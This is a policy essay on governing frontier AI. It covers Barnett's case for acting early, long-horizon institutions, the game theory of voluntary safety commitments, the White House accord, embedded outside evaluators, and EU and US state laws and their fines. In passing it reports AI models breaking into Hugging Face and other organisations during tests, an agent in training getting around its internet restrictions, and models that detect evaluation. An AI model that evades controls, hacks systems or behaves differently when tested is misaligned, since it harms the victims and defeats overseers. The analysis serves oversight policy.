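Governments often have good reason to put off burdensome decisions, since they will know more later and can still act then. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments that wait to act on AI may lose the ability to do so. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have published plans for an international halt to dangerous AI development, so he writes from the view that governments may well need to use that ability.

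His argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which governments can find and monitor because most of them are in a few large data centres. Running the finished model may take only a few, so it is much easier to prevent a dangerous model from being trained than to control its use once it exists.

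Even if a government deleted every copy of the model, it would have no reliable way to prove this to a rival. Developers make many copies during training, and the parameters of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte.

Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. In his judgement, five would be almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible.

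| Reversibility | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | The spread of chips that governments cannot track; society's dependence on AI |
| Reversible | AI companies' political influence; countries' refusal to accept inspections |

Nobody knows in advance which chip sale or model will be the critical one, so Barnett wants governments to act before the evidence is clear, with measures short of a halt. Governments would track AI chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor how data centres use their chips, require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and talk to China.

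Dependence on AI could also worsen the sponsor's position in the earlier example. Suppose that after a few years many more businesses rely on new models, and what she would lose by sponsoring the rule rises from 5 units to 8. Even with a 50% yearly chance of disaster, her expected credit of 7.5 would be less than that loss. If she waits until the danger is obvious, she could have better evidence for the rule but less incentive to sponsor it.

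The strongest objection to early rules is that they may fix the wrong technical details in law. Barnett himself cites estimates that support this objection, in which better methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Two years after a model was trained at Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 operations, a developer could match it with about 10^24 operations at the slowest of those rates, or fewer than 10^22 at the fastest. A threshold fixed in a statute could miss dangerous models long before Congress agreed to change it.

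A regulator with the power to revise thresholds could avoid much of this problem. The objection is weaker against reporting and chip tracking, which would help legislators choose better rules later. A bad threshold is also easier to correct than the release of an open-weight model, because Congress can amend the threshold, however slowly, but a developer cannot recall the model.

But Barnett's measures would burden some companies more than he suggests. He would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. Chip makers would lose some customers, and small firms would depend more on a few giants. How much of this burden is worth accepting depends on how likely governments are to need the option to restrain AI, so people who expect AI to develop slowly have less reason to accept it.

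### Institutions with longer horizons

González-Ricoy (2016), in *Intergenerational institutions and political short-termism*, notes that governments have created a variety of new institutions over recent decades to make politics less short-sighted. Oxford Martin School's *Seeing the wood for the trees* distinguishes legal instruments, which limit short-term decisions, from "foresight units", which give decision-makers better information.

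Finland's Committee for the Future mostly provides information. This permanent parliamentary committee studies long-term trends and technology and responds to the government's report on the future. It can bring a neglected subject to legislators' attention, but it cannot block a bill or force the government to act. Its influence is hard to measure because a change in how members think may not show up in any particular law.

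A similar committee in Congress could help members who know little about AI, but a well-informed legislator would still face the same electoral costs.

Wales went further with a 2015 law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. Its Future Generations Commissioner can review what they do and make recommendations, to which they must respond publicly, but she can't fine them or overturn their decisions. In 2019 the Welsh government rejected a new stretch of motorway near Newport that the commissioner had opposed, but the first minister also cited its cost, so the case doesn't show how much the commissioner's opposition mattered. An AI commissioner with the same powers could embarrass a minister who ignored a warning but could do little about a private developer, since the Welsh duties apply only to public bodies.

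Bodies like these are also easy to abolish. Israel's parliament had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, then let the post lapse. Boston interviewed people in Britain, Finland, New Zealand and the United States about governing for the long term and found the Americans the most pessimistic.

Independent central banks have much more power. A government facing an election may want to cut interest rates, which can bring growth before the vote and inflation after it. Many countries have therefore given control of interest rates to officials whom ministers can't easily dismiss. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates but continued to set the inflation target itself.

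The record of independent central banks is fairly good but not conclusive. In the late twentieth century, rich countries with more independent central banks tended to have lower inflation. But voters who particularly disliked inflation may have been more likely both to demand low inflation and to accept an independent bank, so independence may not explain all of the difference. Independence also didn't prevent the surge in prices in 2021 and 2022.

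Parts of the central bank model could work for AI. Fixed terms and protected funding would make it harder for a president to stop an AI regulator from doing its job, and the regulator could update technical thresholds without waiting for Congress. But a central bank has a target that anyone can check, because statisticians publish the inflation rate every month. AI has no comparable number, and Barnett notes that AI benchmark results are hard to translate into a level of risk. After a year without a catastrophe, the public could not easily tell whether the regulator had done well, been lucky or needlessly blocked useful products.

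A regulator independent of politicians might also depend more on the industry. A central bank can collect most of the data it needs from the whole economy, while an AI regulator would have to get much of its information and many of its experts from a handful of developers. Culpepper expects business to have the most influence under these conditions.

Legislators would still have to create the AI regulator, and they would gain less from it than from an independent central bank. Once a central bank is independent, investors who expect lower inflation may lend to the government at lower interest rates almost immediately, so a finance minister can benefit within her own term. An AI regulator would offer its sponsors no such quick benefit.

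## Do AI companies keep promises that no one can enforce?

Until a legislature creates an AI regulator with real powers, people outside the frontier developers mostly have to rely on the developers' own promises. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and describes voluntary commitments as the one actually used for the most capable systems. Rost also considers them the weakest design of the six. Companies have kept some of these promises but dropped or narrowed others.

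### Why a company might break a promise it believes in

Suppose two AI companies each promise to delay new models for extra safety tests. The invented numbers below show how much each company values each outcome.

| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its promise** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A breaks its promise** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

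If company B keeps its promise, company A gets a payoff of 3 by keeping its own and 4 by breaking it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 1 by keeping its own and 2 by breaking it. A therefore gains 1 by breaking its promise whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up breaking their promises and getting 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept them. This can happen even if both companies were sincere when they promised.

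Now suppose a regulator detects every broken promise and imposes a penalty of 1.5. Breaking the promise is then worth 2.5 if the other company keeps its own and 0.5 if it doesn't, so each company does better by keeping its promise either way. Any penalty above 1 has this effect when every broken promise is detected. If the regulator detected only half of them, the penalty would have to exceed 2.

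Real developers face a strong temptation to break promises that no one can enforce. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that moving money from capability to safety makes business sense only if the next dollar spent on safety earns as much as it would if spent on capability. He cites a leaked filing in which Anthropic reported an operating loss of $8 billion for 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. A company losing that much can't easily give up months of sales.

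But the game leaves out some reasons to keep a promise, including that companies deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each company keeps its promise until the other breaks one, and then never cooperates again. A company that breaks its promise gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. Keeping the promise pays if the chance of another round is always above one half. A developer may not expect another round if it thinks the first company to build superintelligence will win everything.

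Companies may also fear accidents. If releasing an untested model could badly damage a company, being the only one to break the promise might be worth only 2.5 to it instead of 4. With the other numbers unchanged, each company would then want to do whatever the other did, and would keep its promise if it was more than two-thirds sure that its rival would too. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly argues that restraint is rational for the two governments only if each is confident the other is constrained. Outside inspectors could provide that confidence, but in the original game they would not change either company's choice by themselves, because each company does better by breaking its promise even when its rival keeps its own.

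A company that breaks a promise can also lose its reputation and its staff. More than a thousand employees of the leading developers signed the July letter on pacing AI. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and set off a wave of public warnings, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Engineers who can easily find another job can pressure a chief executive in ways that customers rarely can. But employees and customers can react to a broken promise only if they find out about it.

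### What happened to the 2023 White House commitments?

Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, including one to test models before release. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments formally remained in place after the Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody had set up a way to check whether the companies kept them.

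In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used public documents to assess whether companies had kept the eight commitments. They split these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored each company on each question, 480 items in all. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest with their colleagues.

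The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Some of those ten barely develop models of their own, so parts of the commitments hardly applied to them.

The scores for individual promises are more revealing than the averages.

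| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for all the risks listed in the commitments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

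Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps to sell them. Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure matches its scores for individual companies.) The next lowest average, 34%, was for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying them for discoveries. That is surprising, because a company that wants people to claim a reward has good reason to advertise it. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-made audio and images, is inflated because half of the companies didn't make such models and mostly received the points automatically.

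A company could score low and still have kept its promises, because the companies promised to publish information on only one of the eight commitments. A firm with excellent security, for example, might sensibly keep the details secret. Scores can also overstate what a company did. Meta scored a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the promises had changed what companies did, because a company might have tested its models without promising to.

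A more precise promise would not have solved this problem. OpenAI pledged at least 20% of its computing resources to safety, which is much easier to measure than a promise to "empower" a team. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Jan Leike, a former safety researcher at the company, said it had not kept the pledge, and that Altman later reaffirmed the pledge. Settling the dispute would have required internal records of how OpenAI used its chips.

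### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain limits. But each company sets its own limits and can rewrite its framework later.

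In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran the safeguards that the policy required. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on roadmaps for future safety work and regular Risk Reports about the company's models.

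Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The careful developer would be like the company in the game above that keeps its promise alone and gets 1. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could also have made it in 2023, when it made the promise. By 2026, a pause had become far more expensive, after the company's revenue grew more than tenfold in a year.

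The new policy gives outsiders more to examine, since they can check published Risk Reports for errors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of these reports. But Anthropic could replace the old promise without anyone's permission, whereas a company bound by law would first have had to persuade a legislature or regulator to change the rule.

### Companies also paused when no law required it

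If competition always defeated voluntary restraint, no developer would have stopped anything in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both did.

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After Anthropic's models breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the company stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

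OpenAI stopped more work in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. It paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models where they had access to tools, and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later, it announced that it would not release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, Nautilus reported. In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Mynavi News.

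These decisions probably cost both companies a lot, and they are the best evidence that fear of accidents and reputational damage can outweigh the temptation to race. But most of them followed an embarrassing failure, and a company whose agents have just attacked someone else's computers also has to worry about lawsuits. Withholding a model that doesn't reliably obey instructions may be ordinary quality control. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence that a company would stop because of a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

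Outsiders also had to take the companies' word for the August and September pauses, since neither company had yet given evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI decided what to stop and what would justify starting again. A competitor deciding whether to slow down too could not have checked that OpenAI had done so.

### The White House Accord, clause by clause

The September accord fits on one page. Its signatories came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

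Martin used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies that had foreign investors. He notes that the AI accord's signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls, and that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has violated them. He found "will" only in a promise to hold regular meetings. But he gives too little weight to the closing sentence, which is a real promise even if its content is vague. In it, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories state that their companies "are committed to doing this".

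An enforceable rule needs a defined duty, a way to detect a breach, a body able to act and a large enough penalty. The table shows whether each clause meets the first three requirements.

| Clause | What it leaves undefined | Who could detect a breach | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models and prevent unintended hacking | What counts as "robust", and how to measure it | Staff, evaluators or the victim of a hack | Management |
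| An internal team that checks the controls | The team's size, budget and authority | Staff and evaluators | Management |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Who qualifies, what they test and whether they publish | The public, if the company hires nobody | The company, which chooses the auditor |
| An independent committee of the board | What makes a member independent and how quickly the committee must get problems fixed | The public, if the company has to name the members | The board |
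| Regular meetings on safety standards | How often they take place and when a standard is due | The companies themselves | The companies themselves |

The accord fails the fourth test entirely. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it contains no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise the companies. The article welcomes the idea of independent audits, which are routine in banking and healthcare, partly because detailed rules on safeguards could quickly become outdated. That risk is a good reason to let auditors choose some of their methods, but it doesn't justify letting companies ignore the findings.

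David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has argued that existing security laws would punish companies that neglect these problems. Safety advocates reply that such laws apply only after the damage, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents. The threat of a lawsuit may make companies more careful, but a company that skipped an audit and happened to cause no damage would pay nothing. Representative Ro Khanna wants outside auditors to report to a federal agency instead of to the company's leaders, which would at least give the evidence to someone who could use it.

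Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. The force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The accord's signatories left open turning their commitments into law, but it was still voluntary in early December, AP reported.

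Anthropic and OpenAI have both brought in outside evaluators and linked the decision to the accord. But the accord can't be the only reason, because both companies had promised to do this more than two weeks before they signed it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei and Altman both promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.

Evaluators had often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally long before selling it, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from more external testing,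 but the Hugging Face attack did begin during internal testing.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, partly to protect trade secrets, but Anthropic became more flexible as talks continued. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the METR team at Anthropic with the Apollo team at OpenAI.

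| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff, but without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves staff in advance and must be brought in before substantive talks with anyone else |
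| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say that it refused. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee who knows of an undocumented problem could find it hard to get it into a report.

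According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. What it has offered so far is clearly less than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised, though the relationships may deepen as it expects.

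OpenAI presented the new programme as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise and thinks the company may be backing away from it. A vague agreement can do some harm because a company can satisfy it while falling short of a stronger promise it made earlier.

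Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its own promise, at least with METR. Its other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom to do so.

Of the four tests applied to the accord, the evaluator pledge does best on detection. METR can see much of what Anthropic's own risk staff see, and the public can learn when the two disagree about a redaction. METR is also examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August without outside checks. The duty is less well defined, because each company decides what "employee-like" means and which evaluators to admit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators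 should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. That rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but evaluators who want to be invited back still have a reason to soften their criticism.

The pledge gives evaluators almost no power to act on what they find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot choose its examiners, who work for an authority that can order the bank to change its behaviour. If METR concluded that Anthropic was about to train a dangerous model, METR could publish a warning,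 but only Anthropic could decide to stop.

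## Which AI rules bind developers today, and can they be enforced?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can make a company withdraw a dangerous AI model. Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI can publish a warning about such a model but can't force its withdrawal. US state laws don't go as far as the EU's. California's law on frontier developers has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three follow the same template, which mostly requires companies to publish how they manage risks. Two other California laws concern the people who audit AI.

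| Law | Who is covered | Main duty | Start | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of these models in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 training operations | Document the model; above the threshold, also test it, reduce serious risks and report incidents | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Powers only four months old |
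| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | January 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | State sued OpenAI in November, though such a suit can rest on older laws |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who want state recognition | Meet the state's criteria | January 2027, criteria due by January 2028 | Government Operations Agency | Loss of recognition | Not yet in force |
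| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling certain AI audits | Register and stay independent | January 2029 | Government Operations Agency | Removal from the register, referral to the Attorney General | Register not yet due |
| New York RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, but with incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 | Department of Financial Services, Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in force |
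| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027, audits and frameworks January 2028 | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in force |

### How the EU can punish a developer

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

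These duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to convince the Commission in some other way that it complies.

A case could go through five steps:

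1. **Alert.** A panel of independent scientists warns the Commission about a model, a business that builds on the model complains, or the developer itself reports an incident.
2. **Information request.** The Commission asks for documents and sets a deadline. A misleading answer can bring a fine of its own.
3. **Evaluation.** If the documents don't settle the matter, the Commission can test the model or appoint outside experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
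4. **Measures.** The Commission can require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also make the company's own offers binding.
5. **Fine.** The Commission sends the company its preliminary findings, hears the reply and decides. The company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has been able to use these powers only since 2 August 2026, so a fine before the end of the year would be remarkably quick. For comparison, in a contested case under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, it opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. The Commission can send information requests without announcing them, so the public may not see the early stages of an AI case.

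On paper, the EU rules meet all four enforceability requirements that the White House accord failed. They are weakest on models that developers use only internally, which may fall outside the rules because the duties apply to models on the EU market. Models can cause harm before release, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did while still in testing.

In July 2026 the EU delayed a different part of the Act, the "high-risk" rules. These cover particular uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or steering medical devices, rather than frontier models as such. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, The National Law Review reported. It moved the start date for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

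The main argument for the delay was that companies needed technical standards to comply, and these were not ready. That is a fair reason, but it also means that anyone who slows down the standards can slow down the law. The Omnibus left the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models in place.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, was much stricter than its current law. An April 2024 draft, reproduced in California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have set up a Frontier Model Division to review yearly certifications from developers. The bill would also have required safety testing before release and held developers accountable for harm, according to The Hill's *Newsom signs new AI rules*.

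The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how they were used, and could give the public a false sense of security. He then appointed a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 strongly emphasised transparency. A month later, Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow the report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

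Legislators then cut back the new bill too "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

| | SB 53 before the cuts | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
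| Updating who is covered | The Attorney General could do it | A state department advises the legislature |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Excludes contractors |

The committee doesn't link each cut to a particular opponent. It lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opposed, and three more trade associations as opposed unless the bill was amended further. Those three still considered a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" excessive, according to the California Assembly's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a breach before any penalty.

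They also argued, more convincingly, that the law should depend on how risky a model is, not on how much its developer earns. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. Newsom's own experts had warned against thresholds based on company size, and the legislature had just raised the revenue threshold fivefold. SB 53 requires a start-up with billions in investment but few customers to report incidents, yet its section on fines applies only to large developers.

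Anthropic supported SB 53. It wrote that the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed, and that without such a law, competition could give companies an incentive to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs".

### What SB 53 makes a company do

California's SB 53 (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, and whether it uses outside evaluators. The law leaves those decisions to the company. A company that skips a test therefore breaks the law only if it committed to the test in its framework, or if it misleads the public about what it did.

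This makes some previously unenforceable company promises enforceable. But a company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Less than six months after SB 53 passed, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to remove its promise to pause training. If that promise had been in its California framework, Anthropic could have removed it in much the same way. So the law discourages companies from secretly breaking their promises but does little to stop them from openly replacing those promises with weaker ones.

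SB 53 applies to developers' internal use of their models, which the EU rules may not cover. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Loss of control and the theft of a model count only if someone is hurt.

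If a break-in like the one at Hugging Face injured nobody and cost less than $1 billion, it would count only under the one remaining category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A company's lawyers could dispute nearly every part of that description. Before the September cuts, some kinds of incident counted even when they did no harm.

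California did not need SB 53 to sue OpenAI over that attack, because the law leaves the state's other legal remedies in place. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that state attorneys general will open more AI investigations under consumer protection and privacy laws. These older laws could matter more than SB 53 for an incident that has already happened.

California has not planned for much enforcement. According to California Assembly records, legislative staff estimated that the emergency services office, which receives the incident reports, might need a few million dollars a year. They estimated that lawyers to bring cases would cost at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. That minimum would pay for perhaps one or two people.

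### New York cuts its own law to match

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history, except that Governor Kathy Hochul sought changes to the bill instead of vetoing it. She approved it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

Hochul wrote that the original RAISE Act would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Clearer wording can make a law easier to enforce, but vagueness doesn't explain why the amendments also cut the maximum fines by 90%. A first violation could originally have cost a developer up to $10 million and a repeat violation up to $30 million, but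 the limits are now $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act also required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but the final law does neither, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the closest any of these states came to letting a regulator stop a release. California's law has no such ban, and its text replaced much of New York's, so New York's final law appears to lack the ban too.

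New York kept some provisions that California lacks. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and large developers pay fees that help fund oversight. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, can write detailed rules. That office could clarify or tighten the duties as AI changes, while in California only the legislature can change who is covered. If the office hires people who understand frontier models, New York's law may prove stronger in practice than California's, even though the two texts are nearly identical.

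### Illinois requires audits, and California prepares auditors

Illinois passed its law in July 2026 and included the audits that the other two states had dropped. From 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party to audit them every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's audits would have started two years later. Most of the Illinois law applies from 2027, but the duty to have a safety framework also starts in 2028 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

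The auditor checks whether the company complies, not whether its models are safe, so a developer could pass by following an undemanding framework. Still, an auditor might discover that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, which a state lawyer reading published documents probably wouldn't.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors. SB 813 lets auditors apply for state recognition as "independent verification organizations". The companies they assess can pay them, but the amount can't depend on the result. The law does not require any developer to hire a recognised auditor (section 8898.4, in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The final text gives the standards work to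 an existing agency, not to a new commission as Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reported.

Developers still have one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case.

The second law, AB 1405, requires anyone selling certain AI audits from 2029 to register, and bans conflicts of interest such as negotiating for a job with the company under audit. The state can remove auditors who break the rules or refer them to the Attorney General, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). California will therefore have rules for AI auditors before it requires frontier developers to use them. Establishing a reliable profession first makes some sense, because a compulsory audit by an incompetent auditor would be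 worth little. This approach was also much easier to pass, and the Senate approved the final version of SB 813 by 37 votes to none.

### Would the fines deter anyone?

A fine deters a company that considers only money if the fine multiplied by the chance of punishment exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a developer with an annual worldwide turnover of $24 billion would gain $400 million by skipping a test and releasing a model early. The largest EU fine, 3% of turnover, would be $720 million, which would deter the company only if it put the chance of punishment above about 56% (400 ÷ 720). California's $1 million fine could not deter it, because the company would still be $399 million better off if punishment were certain.

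The table includes other scenarios. For example, if the company pays the $720 million fine three years later and can earn 10% a year on the money in the meantime, the fine costs it only about $541 million in today's terms.

| Fine | Cost to the company | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| EU maximum | $720 million | Over 56% |
| EU maximum, paid after three years | $541 million | Over 74% |
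| Half the EU maximum | $360 million | No chance is high enough |
| New York's original fine for a repeat violation | $30 million | No chance is high enough |
| New York or Illinois today, repeat violation | $3 million | No chance is high enough |
| California | $1 million | No chance is high enough |

Even the EU fine deters companies less than its maximum would, because the Commission rarely has reason to impose the maximum for a first breach. At half the maximum, the company would profit from the breach even if it were certain to be fined.

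The cut in New York's fines makes no difference to this company, since it would have ignored the original $30 million too. Removing the audits probably weakened the law more, because audits make violations more likely to be detected. California can fine a company for each violation, but prosecutors would have to prove more than 400 violations for the fines to exceed the company's gain.

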